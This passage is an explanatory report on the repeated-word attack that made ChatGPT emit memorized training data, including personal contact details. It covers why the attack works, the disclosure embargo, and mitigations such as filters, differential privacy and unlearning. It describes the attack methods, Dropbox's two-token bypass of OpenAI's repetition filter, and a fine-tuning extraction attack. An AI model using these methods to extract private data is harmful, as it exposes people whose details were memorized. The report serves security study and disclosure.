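One possible explanation was that OpenAI had trained the model on the same text many times. A small model trained for longer can match a larger one and costs less to run, which matters for a service with millions of users. Because the web has a limited amount of good text, training for longer means repeating it. The team tested the general idea on models that other researchers had trained with between one and 44 passes over subsets of one dataset. The attack could extract a larger share of the data from models trained with more passes. But OpenAI has not published how it trained ChatGPT, so outsiders can't tell whether this explanation applies. It would also explain only why the model had memorized so much, not why repeating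 a word made it emit the text.

The researchers also observed that repeating a single token is unstable. They measured this on the instruct model because OpenAI's interface reported token probabilities for that model but not for the chat model. After about 250 repetitions, the probability that the model would repeat the token again fell rapidly from 90% to below 0.1%. With words of two or three tokens, the probability of another repetition stayed above 99% even after several thousand repetitions.

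Language models usually do the opposite. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) notes in its review of earlier work that repetition tends to sustain itself once it has begun, and that models often repeat themselves when they are uncertain what to write next. These findings don't explain why ChatGPT suddenly stopped repeating the word, and the team had no explanation either.

Their remaining suggestion was that the repeated word imitates a special token that marks the end of a document. Developers usually join many documents together for training and put this token between them. A model learns to ignore the text before the token when predicting what comes after it. OpenAI does not let users type the token. If a long run of "poem" had the same effect, the model would ignore the instructions in the prompt and begin a new document, as a base model does.

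To test this, the researchers examined the internal representations of LLaMA 7B, an open-weight model that also diverges. As a token was repeated, its representation quickly became similar to that of the model's beginning-of-text marker. This did not happen with ordinary text. The evidence is limited because LLaMA 7B did not emit training data when it diverged.

### Repeated words that look like the start of a text

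*Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) explains much of what happens inside such a model. The explanation depends on attention, the part of a language model that combines information from different tokens. At each step, attention takes a weighted average over the current token and all the tokens before it.

Many models give a very large weight to the first token of a text, whatever that token is. Researchers call this an attention sink, and it seems to be useful. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) argues that the sink slows the mixing of information between tokens, which makes a model less sensitive to small changes in the prompt.

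Yona and colleagues studied how the model identifies the first token. In Llama 2, the first attention layer gives most of its weight to tokens other than the current one. The first token has nothing before it, so the layer can only use the token itself, which produces a distinctive result. A few neurons in a later layer respond to that result by adding very large values to the token's internal representation. The layers after that give the token a large share of their attention.

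In effect, the first layer detects only that there is nothing different to combine a token with. This is true of the first token, and also of a token that follows hundreds of copies of itself.

The mathematics is fairly short. Let v be the vector that represents the repeated word, and suppose that k other tokens, with vectors v₁ to vₖ, come before n copies of it. The attention weights α add up to 1, and all the copies have the same vector, so the weighted average for the last copy is

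v + Σ αⱼ (vⱼ − v), with j running from 1 to k.

For a word that stands alone, the average is simply v. The sum is therefore the whole difference between the two cases. As the text gets longer, attention spreads out, and no single token can have a weight of more than e^δ/n, where δ is a constant that depends on the model. If no vector is longer than r, the difference is at most

2rk·e^δ / n,

which shrinks towards zero as n grows. The instructions at the start of the prompt count for less and less, until the last "poem" looks to the model just like a text that consists of one word. Yona and colleagues prove that the same holds after any number of layers. Information about position does not prevent it, because these models use position only to calculate the weights.

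The proof describes what happens in the limit, but the effect appears at practical lengths. On Llama 2, repeating a word such as "cat" 500 times brought the first layer's output close to its output for the word alone. Creating a false attention sink took 450 repetitions on the first LLaMA, 1,000 on Llama 2 and 4,000 on a version of Llama 3. When the researchers switched off the neurons that add the large values, the values fell for both the true first token and the repeated ones. This is better evidence than a resemblance between the two, because it shows that the same neurons are responsible for both.

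Later work supports the part of the account about first tokens. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) tested different tokens in the first position. In a Llama 2 model, 31,887 of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary set off the extreme values there. The paper gives the same reason, that a first token can attend only to itself.

These findings support the suggestion that repetition makes a model start afresh, except that the repeated word resembles any token at the start of a text, not specifically a special marker. They may also explain why repeating a single token makes the model unstable when repeating a longer word does not. In a word of two tokens, each token always has a different one nearby to attend to, so the first layer should be less likely to treat it as the start of a text. The findings don't show whether OpenAI trained the model on the same text many times.

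The explanation also has gaps. Some words, including "dust" and "bit", did not create attention sinks in Llama 2 however often the researchers repeated them, and they do not know why. They could not examine ChatGPT, because its weights are not public. Most importantly, they acknowledge that they have not explained how an attention sink leads to a leak of training data. In their main example of a leak, Pythia, an open model with public training data, responded to 50 repetitions of "as" with a passage about 3D printing. The passage resembles a web page in the training set, but the wording is different, so it would not have counted as memorized under the 50-token rule.

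Ko, Billa and colleagues (2025), in *Retracing the Past*, looked at what happens just before a leak. They gave a large Llama 2 model 500 prompts that each asked it to repeat a token, and it diverged in 78% of cases. They measured its uncertainty at each step by the entropy of its predictions,

H = −Σ p(u) log p(u),

where p(u) is the probability of each possible next token u. Entropy is low when the model strongly favours one token and high when many seem about equally likely. When the model emitted memorized text, a sustained period of high entropy came first. In one example, it repeated a euro sign, became highly uncertain, and then recited "The Lord is my shepherd". When it diverged into nonsense, the rise was usually smaller or shorter. High entropy did not guarantee a leak, but leaks did not seem to happen without it.

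This fits reasonably well with the idea of a false start. A document can begin in almost any way, so a model that has lost track of its instructions in this way should be very uncertain about what comes next. Once it happens to write the opening words of a passage it has memorized, the rest of the passage becomes easy to predict.

None of this explains why ChatGPT leaked so much more than other models. Nasr and colleagues tried the attack on 12 open models, and all of them diverged, one of them in 85% of attempts. Yet they almost never diverged into memorized text. The largest LLaMA model did so in less than 0.14% of cases, whereas 0.79% of its output was memorized text when it was prompted with snippets of Wikipedia. Repetition therefore extracted less training data than ordinary prompts from LLaMA, but far more from ChatGPT. Heavier memorization might account for part of the difference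 between the models, but it alone would not explain this reversal. The cause may lie in how OpenAI trained or aligned its model, which only OpenAI could investigate. When the researchers sent the company a draft of their paper on 30 August 2023, they could still only guess why the attack worked.

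## August to December 2023: the 90-day embargo and publication

OpenAI could block the attack without knowing why it worked, because every message to ChatGPT passed through its servers. Nasr and colleagues gave the company 90 days to act before they published, citing Project Zero's disclosure policy.

| Date in 2023 | Event | Days from the report to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 11 July | Milad Nasr notices ChatGPT's odd replies | 50 before |
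| 31 July | The team finds training data in the replies | 30 before |
| Early August | Other people post about the same behaviour | about 4 weeks before |
| 30 August | The team sends OpenAI a draft of its paper | 0 |
| 28 November | The team publishes the paper | 90 after |
| 30 November | A reporter still gets ChatGPT to diverge | 92 after |
| 4 December | A news site reports a policy warning for users who ask for endless repetition | 96 after |

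Council (2023), in *How Googlers cracked an SF rival's tech model with a single word*, pointed out that most of the researchers worked at Google DeepMind, which competes with OpenAI, and that the paper appeared just as ChatGPT turned a year old. Keeping to the standard 90-day embargo made it harder to accuse them of picking the date to embarrass a rival.

Project Zero's usual 30-day wait after a patch would have done little good, because ChatGPT's users had nothing to install. Later researchers have kept the 90-day convention. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), based on experiments from August and September 2025, also came out after a 90-day window.

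### Reporting a flaw with a draft paper

The team reported the flaw by sending OpenAI a draft research paper, then discussed the details of the attack with the company. A conventional bug report names the affected version and lists the steps to reproduce the fault, but the paper also had to show that the output came from training data, which is hard for an outsider to prove. The team told OpenAI 30 days after recognising the training data on 31 July. During that month, other people were posting about the same behaviour.

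A short note at the start of August, with the prompt and a few of the matching passages, might have been enough for OpenAI to confirm the flaw. OpenAI had the training set and could have searched it, as it had done for the GPT-2 researchers. Although a month is quick for a paper, it is a long time to wait before reporting a flaw that anyone can trigger by typing a sentence.

### What the embargo kept secret

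The case for an embargo was strong. The attack was cheap, took no special skill and exposed real people's contact details. Anyone who read the paper could have tried it the same day. OpenAI could protect all its users at once by changing the service.

The researchers also believed that the attack was specific to gpt-3.5-turbo, since it had not worked on any other production model they tested. If so, one company could deal with the whole problem, and publication would not expose anyone else's service. Later results weakened this argument. In the conference version of their work, Nasr and colleagues report using a divergence attack to extract 23 training examples from Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for $113, or about $5 per example, compared with two cents or less for ChatGPT. In January 2024, Dropbox extracted memorized text from GPT-4 by repeating phrases of more than one token. So the paper probably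 also gave attackers a starting point, though a much less productive one, against other models.

The main argument against the embargo is that the prompt was not a secret. Several people had posted about it in early August, and Dropbox had been studying something similar since April. That summer, its engineers published their finding that long runs of repeated characters could make OpenAI's models ignore their instructions and write unrelated text. On 26 October, with about a month of the embargo left, the engineers put 16,000 copies of "dog" between two questions. The model did not answer the first question, and its response to the second was "It is to be a good person", repeated until it ran out of space.

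Dropbox thought such replies were hallucinations, meaning content the model had made up. Other people seem to have treated them as a curiosity. BGR's *This Bizarre Trick Broke ChatGPT's Computer Brain* describes a Reddit user who asked ChatGPT for the letter A as many times as possible and eventually got what looked like text from a French bulldog breeder's website, including a health guarantee for the puppies. One theory on Reddit was that ChatGPT had instructions to avoid repeating itself.

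The embargo mainly withheld the fact that some of this text was copied from the training data, along with the measurements of how much. This was worth withholding because anyone who knew it could use an amusing glitch to collect phone numbers. But it was hard to keep secret, since anyone could have pasted a suspicious passage into a search engine and might have found the page it came from.

Project Zero set deadlines partly because attackers often find the same flaws as researchers. The August posts fit that pattern, but they seem to support a shorter embargo more than no embargo. If the attack had been published immediately, every attacker would have learned what the text was before OpenAI could respond. There is no public evidence that anyone used the attack maliciously in those months, although only OpenAI could have checked its records.

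The secrecy also disadvantaged companies that built on OpenAI's models. Dropbox used the models in features for its customers, and in October it was still working out for itself why repetition had such strange effects. With a private warning, Dropbox would have known that the models' replies might contain somebody's personal details.

### Models that people had already downloaded

The team also sent early drafts to the developers of the open models in the study, including GPT-Neo, LLaMA, Falcon and Mistral. An embargo could do much less for these models, because their developers could not patch copies that people had already downloaded or see who was attacking them.

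There was also less to keep secret, because the method that worked best on these models came from the GPT-2 study and had been public since 2020. The training data for GPT-Neo and some of the others was public too, so an attacker could download it. Nasr and colleagues accept that extracting text from such fully open models is not yet a practical threat. Extraction was a more serious concern for models such as LLaMA and Mistral, whose developers had released the weights but not the training data.

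Early notice still had some use for developers whose model weights had already been downloaded. They could check the findings, prepare advice for people using the model, and change how they trained the next version. But these steps did not have to be finished by a particular day and did not make the existing copies safer, so the 90 days were a courtesy to the developers.

### The people whose details leaked

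ChatGPT had emitted personal information about dozens of people. The 2023 paper describes how the researchers notified the models' developers but mentions no attempt to notify those people. The GPT-2 team, which included some of the same researchers, had at least asked permission from the person whose contact details appeared in its main example.

Coordinated disclosure has no obvious place for people whose personal data a model has memorized. CERT/CC's guide covers vendors, mediators, and the people who run or use a product, but someone whose phone number is in a model's weights may never have used the model. The usual practice of keeping a flaw private while the vendor fixes it works better when the people at risk are the vendor's customers and will receive the fix.

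Even if the leaked details were already on the public web, taking a page down leaves the model's memorized copy in place. The leak shows one problem with the "publicly available information" approach to training data, which Justin Sherman, founder of the research firm Global Cyber Strategies, called "incredibly reductive and outdated" (quoted in Iyer, 2023, *New Study Suggests ChatGPT Vulnerability with Potential Privacy Implications*).

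Contacting the people whose details had leaked would have been awkward, because the researchers would have had to use those details to reach them. The recipients could have done little beyond complaining to OpenAI or changing a phone number. Still, they were the ones exposed, and a warning would have let them decide for themselves. This objection does not count against the delay itself, because publishing in August would have warned only those who read machine learning papers.

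### The reasons for publishing

Nasr and colleagues gave three reasons for publishing in November. They believed the finding was now safe to share. They wanted to draw more attention to data security and the weaknesses of alignment. They also wanted to warn developers against using language models in privacy-sensitive applications "without extreme safeguards".

A private report to OpenAI could not have warned the other companies that were presumably relying on the kinds of test that had made ChatGPT look safe. They needed to know that a model could pass these tests and still leak training data.

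The belief that publication was safe depended on what OpenAI had done, which the paper does not describe or date. Its acknowledgements thank the company for "their collaboration in mitigating the vulnerability", which implies that OpenAI had taken some action before publication.

### Reporters try the prompt

Journalists began testing the attack as soon as the paper came out. 404 Media's *Google Researchers' Attack Prompts ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data*, the first news report, describes a failed attempt using the word "poem". ChatGPT refused, and a summary of the exchange read "Repeating 'poem' request denied". Dark Reading's *Simple Hacking Technique Can Extract ChatGPT Training Data* reports trying some of the paper's prompts without success and says it was unclear whether OpenAI had fixed anything.

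Two other outlets did get ChatGPT to diverge. According to Engadget's *A 'silly' attack made ChatGPT reveal real phone numbers and email addresses*, asking ChatGPT to repeat "reply" endlessly eventually produced somebody's name and Skype ID. Council, writing for SFGATE, tried "ripe" on the free version on 30 November, two days after publication. ChatGPT began producing other text, including correctly attributed quotations from Richard Bach and Toni Morrison.

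The two failures are weak evidence of a fix, because even before OpenAI changed anything, the attack worked only some of the time and its success depended heavily on which word ChatGPT was asked to repeat. The successes are more informative, because a complete block would have prevented them. They do not show how much training data ChatGPT was still leaking, since neither article describes a test like the researchers' 50-token comparison. Without such a test, a Skype ID in the output could have been invented rather than copied from training data.

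Some of the coverage was more definite about the fix than the evidence allowed. 404 Media reported that the researchers had told OpenAI about the flaw and that the company had patched it. Engadget dated the patch to 30 August, but that was the day the researchers sent their draft. In the 2023 paper, Nasr and colleagues thank OpenAI for helping to mitigate the flaw but do not say that the attack had been blocked. In the 2025 conference version, they write that the attack "has been patched".

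Dropbox's account of the timing is also inconsistent. It says in one place that OpenAI began filtering repeated tokens after the paper's publication, and in another that the filtering had begun by then. The refusal it shows as evidence dates from 4 January 2024. Perhaps OpenAI had a partial block by 28 November and extended it over the following weeks, which would explain why reporters got different results.

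### A warning about the terms of service

On 4 December, 404 Media published a follow-up, *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words 'Forever' Is Now a Terms of Service Violation*. The article described the technique as banned and reported that ChatGPT now flagged such requests as violations of OpenAI's terms of service and content policy.

The warning was more tentative. In the test described in Neowin's *Asking ChatGPT to repeat a word may now be a violation of its terms*, ChatGPT told the user that the request "may violate our content policy or terms of service". Neowin checked the terms and found no rule against repeating words. The closest clause prohibited using "any automated or programmatic method to extract data or output", except as permitted through OpenAI's programming interface. Typing one request into the chat window is not obviously an automated method. The researchers had sent their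 queries through the programming interface, so the exception might have covered them.

Neowin asked OpenAI whether prompts for repetition now broke its policies, and OpenAI declined to comment. Reporters had therefore only inferred the ban from an automated message. Warning users may have been the quickest way to stop the prompt, so the message does not show that OpenAI had adopted a new rule. Such a rule would have been an odd response to a security report, since people with bad intentions would be the least likely to obey it, while researchers might have stopped testing.

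Other outlets guessed at the company's motives. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Now Refuses To Repeat A Word Forever, Here's Why* reports that ChatGPT refused to repeat "computer" in a Business Insider test, and suggests that OpenAI had added a new guardrail. Low, in *OpenAI Says You're Not Allowed To Ask ChatGPT To Repeat Words Endlessly*, thought the research was the most likely reason. The timing makes that plausible, but the headline attributes a statement to OpenAI when users had only seen a warning.

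### What OpenAI confirmed

404 Media, Dark Reading and SFGATE each wrote that OpenAI had not immediately responded to their questions, and Engadget also got no reply. None of their reports includes confirmation from OpenAI that it had received the draft, that the text was training data or that it had changed ChatGPT. The evidence that it cooperated in 2023 comes from the researchers.

OpenAI did comment publicly on memorization a few weeks later, after The New York Times sued it in December, citing examples of ChatGPT reproducing articles almost word for word. Fortune (2024) reported on 8 January that OpenAI called such "regurgitation" a "rare bug" that it was "working to drive to zero", and said the newspaper might have manipulated its prompts. "Rare" fairly describes the 0.02% that Nasr and colleagues measured with random snippets of Wikipedia, but it fits much less well with the 3% they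 measured with repeated words.

OpenAI was more forthcoming in private. Dropbox reported its own version of the attack to OpenAI on 24 January 2024, and OpenAI asked for 90 days to investigate. According to Dropbox, OpenAI soon confirmed that the findings were training data extraction vulnerabilities.

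## After publication: filters, new attacks and remedies in training

The researchers who found the repeated-word attack thought it would be easy to block but warned that a vendor can patch an exploit without fixing the vulnerability behind it.

The researchers compared the attack to SQL injection, an old way of attacking websites through SQL, the language used to give commands to databases. Suppose a website looks up its customers by pasting whatever they type as a username into an SQL command. An attacker can type a username that ends the command early and adds another, "drop table users", which deletes the whole list of customers. A firewall that rejects any request containing "drop table" would stop this attack, but the attacker could still insert commands worded differently. The usual fix is a prepared statement, which sends the command and the customer's text to the database separately,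 so the database never treats the text as a command.

In ChatGPT's case, the exploit was asking the model to repeat a word. The researchers identified two underlying vulnerabilities: the model had memorized a lot of training data, and it could diverge. Refusing such requests or filtering out repetitive prompts could stop the exploit but would leave both vulnerabilities in place.

The comparison makes language models look easier to fix than they are. Prepared statements take a website almost no effort to use and completely prevent SQL injection, but no known remedy for memorization is both as easy and as thorough.

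### A filter for single tokens

By 4 January 2024, OpenAI was using a filter to reject API prompts that repeated a single token many times, though Dropbox's account leaves the filter's starting date unclear. The filter closely matched the published attack, which had worked only with single-token words.

Four days later, Dropbox's engineers got around it with "jq_THREADS", a two-token string they had found by chance during security testing. When they sent GPT-3.5 a prompt containing 2,048 copies, it replied with a description of jq, a small program for processing data, much of it copied from jq's online documentation. Four sentences contained matching stretches of 11, 43, 21 and 37 tokens. None of these meets the 50-token rule that Nasr and colleagues used, but two are well above 25 tokens, the longest chance overlap they had found in news articles, and all four come from the same page. Dropbox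 reasonably concluded that the model had memorized the page.

The next day, the engineers sent GPT-4 a prompt with 12,000 copies of a different two-token phrase. It replied with twelve verses of Genesis, almost word for word as they appear in a 2016 edition of the Bible. The prompt did not produce this result every time. Genesis is public and must appear in the training data very often, so the result is weak evidence of how much private text GPT-4 might have leaked. But it showed that repetition could make the stronger model produce memorized text, which the 2023 attack had failed to do.

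These results are compatible with the 2023 finding that words of several tokens never caused divergence, because the two experiments used different prompts. Nasr and colleagues had asked the model to write such a word over and over. Dropbox's engineers put the copies in the prompt themselves, so the model had to process thousands of repeated tokens before it wrote anything. When they instead asked GPT-4 to repeat "poem secret" forever, it produced more than 10,700 tokens of correct repetition, consistent with the 2023 finding. That finding therefore held for requests to repeat a word, but it was a poor guide to which prompts a filter should block.

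Dropbox reported the new attack on 24 January, and OpenAI soon confirmed it. By 29 January, OpenAI's interface was also blocking prompts that repeated the two-token string. OpenAI had asked for 90 days before publication, the software industry's standard embargo, but allowed Dropbox to publish early, on 19 March. Extending a filter evidently takes much less than 90 days.

The engineers had also reported that some short requests kept OpenAI's servers busy for a long time. Their request for endless copies of "poem secret" was still running when the connection timed out after ten minutes, and they estimated that a full reply might take half an hour. An attacker could use such requests to overload the service or run up somebody's bill. OpenAI added a time limit on its servers but did not confirm the finding as a bug. A change to a service after a report therefore doesn't prove that the vendor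 considers the reported problem a security flaw.

OpenAI's filters protected only people who used the models through OpenAI. Dropbox warned that repeated-token attacks also worked on other companies' models and on open-weight models, and that organisations running their own copies would need their own defences.

### Leaks that the filters did not cover

Google released its Gemini models after the attack on ChatGPT became public. When Nasr and colleagues tried a divergence attack on Gemini 1.5 Pro, 44% of 3,750 replies diverged. Only 0.35% of the tokens in those replies were memorized text, which came from 23 training documents. The share for ChatGPT was around 3%. A model can therefore diverge often but rarely leak training data, so a vendor that tests for divergence needs to check what the model writes afterwards.

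The researchers' other new attack used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which lets customers train its models further on examples they supply. The researchers fine-tuned chat models to continue a piece of text, as a base model does, instead of answering it. They then prompted the customised models with ordinary snippets of Wikipedia, which a filter for repeated tokens would not block.

Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on 1,000 examples of text that the first attack had extracted raised the memorized share of its output in this test from 0.08% to 16.87%. Fine-tuning it on 1,000 ordinary documents instead raised the share to 4.27%. With the extracted text, GPT-4's share rose from 0.60% to 11.35%. The researchers excluded anything that appeared in the fine-tuning examples, so the models must have memorized the remaining text during their original training.

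This is the best evidence that blocking the first exploit had left the vulnerability in place. The new attack was also easier to target at a specific document. Given the beginning of a document, a fine-tuned model could sometimes continue it, and it reproduced at least 50 tokens for about 4% of the book excerpts the researchers tried. However, the new attack extracted fewer personal details than the repeated-word attack. In the main test, the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 produced only four phone numbers or email addresses.

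Even fine-tuning may not expose everything a model has memorized. The researchers repeated the test on the chat version of Llama 2, whose base version is public. Fine-tuning raised the chat model's share from zero to 1.44%, still far below the base model's 4.11%.

Nasr and colleagues expect this attack to be harder to patch without significant changes to how vendors offer fine-tuning. A vendor could screen customers' examples, but the attack worked with ordinary documents, which look much like what a legitimate customer might supply. A more lasting remedy would have to deal with the memorized text itself.

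### Removing duplicates

Models are more likely to memorize text that appears many times in their training data, so an obvious step is to remove the repeats before training. The Pythia models allow a direct test of this because their developers trained two versions of each, one on the original data and one on data without duplicate documents. Nasr and colleagues generated a billion tokens from each version.

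| Model | Training data | Share of output that was memorized | Estimated number of distinct memorized sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1.4 billion weights | Original | 0.453% | 4.37 million |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion weights | Duplicates removed | 0.578% | 4.15 million |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion weights | Original | 0.548% | 6.76 million |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion weights | Duplicates removed | 0.596% | 6.76 million |

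Removing duplicates lowered the estimated total by 5% for the smaller model and hardly at all for the larger one. Both models emitted memorized text slightly more often than before, which the researchers could not explain. They thought the deduplication had been too coarse. For example, a program that deletes only whole duplicate documents will miss an email signature that appears in hundreds of different messages.

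Repetition does matter, though. *Hubble* (2025) describes models built to study memorization, whose developers inserted chosen texts, including synthetic biographies, into the training data a known number of times. When a biography appeared 16 times in the training data of a model with eight billion weights, an attacker who already knew most of the biography could infer a missing detail with nearly 100% accuracy. An attacker who knew only the person's name did much worse.

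The models also output personal details when the training data contained paraphrases of a biography instead of exact copies. Removing duplicates would therefore do little to protect someone whose phone number appears on many pages with different wording.

The same experiments suggest two other precautions. Memorization was weaker when the developers mixed the same number of copies into 500 billion tokens of training data instead of 100 billion. A model given the inserted texts only in the first quarter of its training had not memorized them by the end, while one given them only in the last quarter memorized more than usual. *Hubble* therefore recommends putting sensitive data early in training, although a developer who can identify that data could leave it out instead.

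The advice about timing may not hold for larger models either. *Apertus* (2025) reports signs of the opposite effect in two open models, with eight billion and 70 billion weights. Book passages from the first nine trillion tokens of training seemed to leave a stronger trace than later ones. The *Hubble* models in the timing experiment had only one billion weights and were trained on 100 billion tokens.

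Apertus's developers mainly relied on a different precaution, called goldfish loss. During training, the error calculation skips some tokens, so the model never learns to predict every token of a passage. If it later starts to recite the passage, it will probably go wrong at one of the skipped tokens. The developers inserted book passages into the training data up to 128 times and found that the models' continuations resembled the originals no more closely than they resembled books the models had never seen. Their similarity measure counts matching words in the right order, even with gaps between them, so it should have detected many near-copies too. The result is promising, but the method can't help a model that has already finished training.

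### Checking what a model writes

A vendor can also compare each reply with the training data and hold back any copied text. This output filter has an important advantage over OpenAI's prompt filters because it does not depend on how the attacker got the text out.

Near-copies are a serious problem for filters. Google tests its Gemma models by giving them 50 tokens from a training document and comparing their next 50 with the original. It counts a passage as approximately memorized if the two differ by no more than 10%, or five tokens. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), approximate memorization was about 24 times as common as exact memorization, on average. A filter that looked only for 50 identical tokens would miss almost all of the approximately memorized text.

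A filter sensitive enough to catch every near-copy with five changes would also block a great many ordinary phrases. The five changes split the remaining 45 tokens into at most six unbroken runs, so the longest run must contain at least eight tokens. The filter would therefore have to react to any run of eight matching tokens, or about six words. A higher threshold would let more copies through and still block some legitimate quotations, such as verses from Genesis.

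The 24-to-1 ratio probably varies a good deal between models. When Nasr's team tested ChatGPT on strings it was known to have memorized, allowing for small errors only about doubled the number of endings counted as correct. Google's report also found no personal information in the memorized output of any Gemma 3 model, which suggests that near-copies of personal information were rare.

Another option is to interfere with memorized text while the model is producing it. Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, look for places where a model predicts a token with much more confidence than a comparable model that has seen the text less often. For each token xᵢ, they calculate

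log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) − log q(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where p is the probability given by the model under test and q is the probability given by the comparison model. A common phrase is easy for both models to predict, so the difference is small. A large difference suggests that the first model is reciting.

Their method monitors the model's internal activity for signs of recitation and makes a correction only when the signal passes a threshold. It suppressed memorized text about as well as strong existing methods and used between a hundredth and a tenth of the computation of the optimization-based ones. In several settings, though not all, it also did less damage to the model's other abilities. Like an output filter, it would protect an open-weight model only if the person running the model kept it switched on.

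### Training with a privacy guarantee

Differential privacy is the only one of these remedies that comes with a mathematical guarantee. Let A be the training procedure, and let D and D′ be two training sets that differ only in that D′ lacks one particular sequence of text. For every set S of possible trained models, the procedure must satisfy

P(A(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(A(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

If ε and δ are small, training without that sequence would have been almost as likely to produce the same model, so the model can't reveal much about it. To achieve this, the training software limits how much any one sequence can change the weights at each step, then adds enough random noise to hide its influence.

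Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in *VaultGemma*, used this method to train a Google model with one billion weights from scratch. They set ε to 2 and δ to about one in ten billion. In the worst case, therefore, the presence of any one sequence of 1,024 tokens in the training data could make a given result about 7.4 times as likely, apart from the tiny allowance for δ. The researchers tested the finished model with the openings of about a million training passages and found no exact or approximate memorization. All the versions of Gemma trained without differential privacy had memorized a detectable amount.

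The guarantee covers individual sequences rather than people or facts. The training data could include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counts separately. The limits multiply, so for text that appears in seven sequences the factor rises from e² to e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million, a limit too loose to guarantee much. The guarantee also weakens in this way for someone whose phone number appears on many web pages.

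The private model is much less capable than Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of similar size. It scored 11.24 against 39.75 on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, and 39.09 against 61.04 on HellaSwag, which tests common sense. Sinha and colleagues say it is about as useful as non-private models from roughly five years earlier. Differential privacy may not account for the whole gap, since Gemma 3 also had a newer design and training recipe.

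Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, found that the private model also made more false statements. They asked each model to write encyclopedia articles, then used another language model to measure what share of the claims the real Wikipedia articles supported. On science topics, the private model scored 39.5% and Gemma 3 1B scored 50.4%. On AI topics, the scores were 43.2% and 51.9%. The largest version of GPT-2 scored 39.1% on the science topics, almost the same as the private model's score, even though OpenAI had released GPT-2 before any of those Wikipedia articles existed.

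In a smaller experiment, the same researchers trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places. When they set ε to 13 or lower, the model learned none of them, even those it was trained on 900 times. Differential privacy limits the influence of rare information, whether it is a private phone number or an obscure fact about chemistry. A model trained this way therefore loses useful knowledge along with the private details, and it often produces a made-up answer instead of "I don't know".

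Some researchers doubt that the leak is serious enough to justify such a tradeoff. *Position* (2025) calls verbatim copying of training data an overrated threat to privacy, especially for text that appeared fewer than four times. It argues that developers train on huge, varied collections of mostly public text with few repeats, so a model has little chance to memorize any one passage. The *Hubble* experiments partly support this. Standard tests for whether a text was in the training data did barely better than chance when the text had appeared only once.

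This is a strong argument against using differential privacy for ordinary web text, because the guarantee is strongest for text that appears once, which is the least likely to leak. It is a weaker argument for ignoring leaks altogether, because people's contact details often appear in many places, and Nasr's team confirmed memorized personal details in about one in six of the ChatGPT outputs they examined. Differential privacy is also easier to justify for a model trained on confidential material such as medical records, where even a rare leak could do real harm.

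### Removing text from a finished model

Developers who find a leak after training can try unlearning, which means changing the model so that it loses particular text. One common method, gradient ascent, reverses the usual training step, adjusting the weights to make the unwanted text less likely. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning methods for language models, concludes that gradient ascent often suppresses text without erasing it. The text can return when someone uses an adversarial prompt or fine-tunes the model on unrelated data. Although this kind of unlearning changes the weights, it is closer to patching an exploit than to fixing the vulnerability.

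It is also difficult to remove one text without damaging others. *Hubble* tested three methods on a model that had seen certain book passages and biographies 256 times each, trying to make it forget half of them and keep the rest. None succeeded, because each method weakened the model's memory of both the chosen texts and similar texts it was supposed to keep. *Hubble* concludes that current methods still erase knowledge of a whole type of text instead of the selected examples.

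Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, tried to remove memorized text without listing the passages to forget. Their method uses curvature, a measure of how sharply a model's error rises when its weights move in a given direction. Moving the weights in a direction that many kinds of text depend on raises the average error a lot, while moving them in a direction the model uses only to recite one passage hardly changes it.

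The researchers wrote each table of weights W as a sum of simple components,

W = Σ Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ,

and estimated the curvature of each one. They kept the components with the highest curvature until these made up 60% of the total, then deleted the rest. They did this in three layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open model with public training data.

The edit reduced the share of a set of memorized passages that the model reproduced exactly from 99.9% to 3.4%. The model still reproduced 16.1% of a separate set of famous quotations, compared with 60% after a competing method that needs examples of the text to be forgotten.

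The edited model kept between 95% and 106% of its original accuracy on tests of logical reasoning, but only 66% to 74% on mathematics and 74% to 86% on questions that required it to recall facts. In one example, it solved a problem about sheep correctly until the last step, where it added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. It lost rare facts most readily. Its accuracy at naming companies' chief executives fell by 78%, while its knowledge of common facts, such as countries' largest cities, barely changed. Like differential privacy, the remedy did not reliably separate rare facts from private details.

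A more recent result suggests that the damage to the model isn't always so severe. *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (2026) reports that training two Pythia models further on text they had generated sharply reduced the amount of training data an attacker could extract. The models' scores on four standard tests stayed the same or improved. But those tests cover school science and common sense, not recall of obscure facts, which is where Merullo and colleagues saw some of the worst damage. It would also be useful to know whether the memorized text returns after fine-tuning, as it does with some other methods.

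The most thorough option is exact unlearning, which means retraining the model from scratch without the unwanted text. Yet publishing the new model can make the old one easier to attack. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* (2025) describes an attack that uses the differences between the two models to work out what the developers removed. Attacking the retrained model alone recovered almost none of the removed text. Using both models recovered more than attacking the old model alone, with at least 40% more exact matches in most tests and more than twice as many in some.

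Software vendors face a similar problem, because attackers compare a program before and after a security patch to find the flaw it fixed. Users are usually advised to install the patch quickly. But updating one's own copy of an open-weight model doesn't protect the people whose data the old version memorized, because an attacker can keep that version.

### Retiring the model

If a vendor has the only copy of a model, it can stop the leak by withdrawing the model, even if nobody understands why the leak happened. Nobody can then send the model prompts, and an attacker can't compare it with its replacement unless they saved enough of its output. However, customers have to move their products to a different model and test them again.

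Whether retiring a model solves the problem depends on its replacement. A new model trained on the same web pages may memorize the same details, and a vendor that tests only the finished chatbot may not notice. Google's Gemma models are a fairly encouraging example. Sinha and colleagues found that successive versions memorized less, which they attribute to changes in design and training, and these versions avoided the serious drawbacks of differential privacy. However, retiring an open-weight model like Gemma mostly means persuading people to switch to a newer version.

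## 2023 to 2026: what vendors' reporting rules accept

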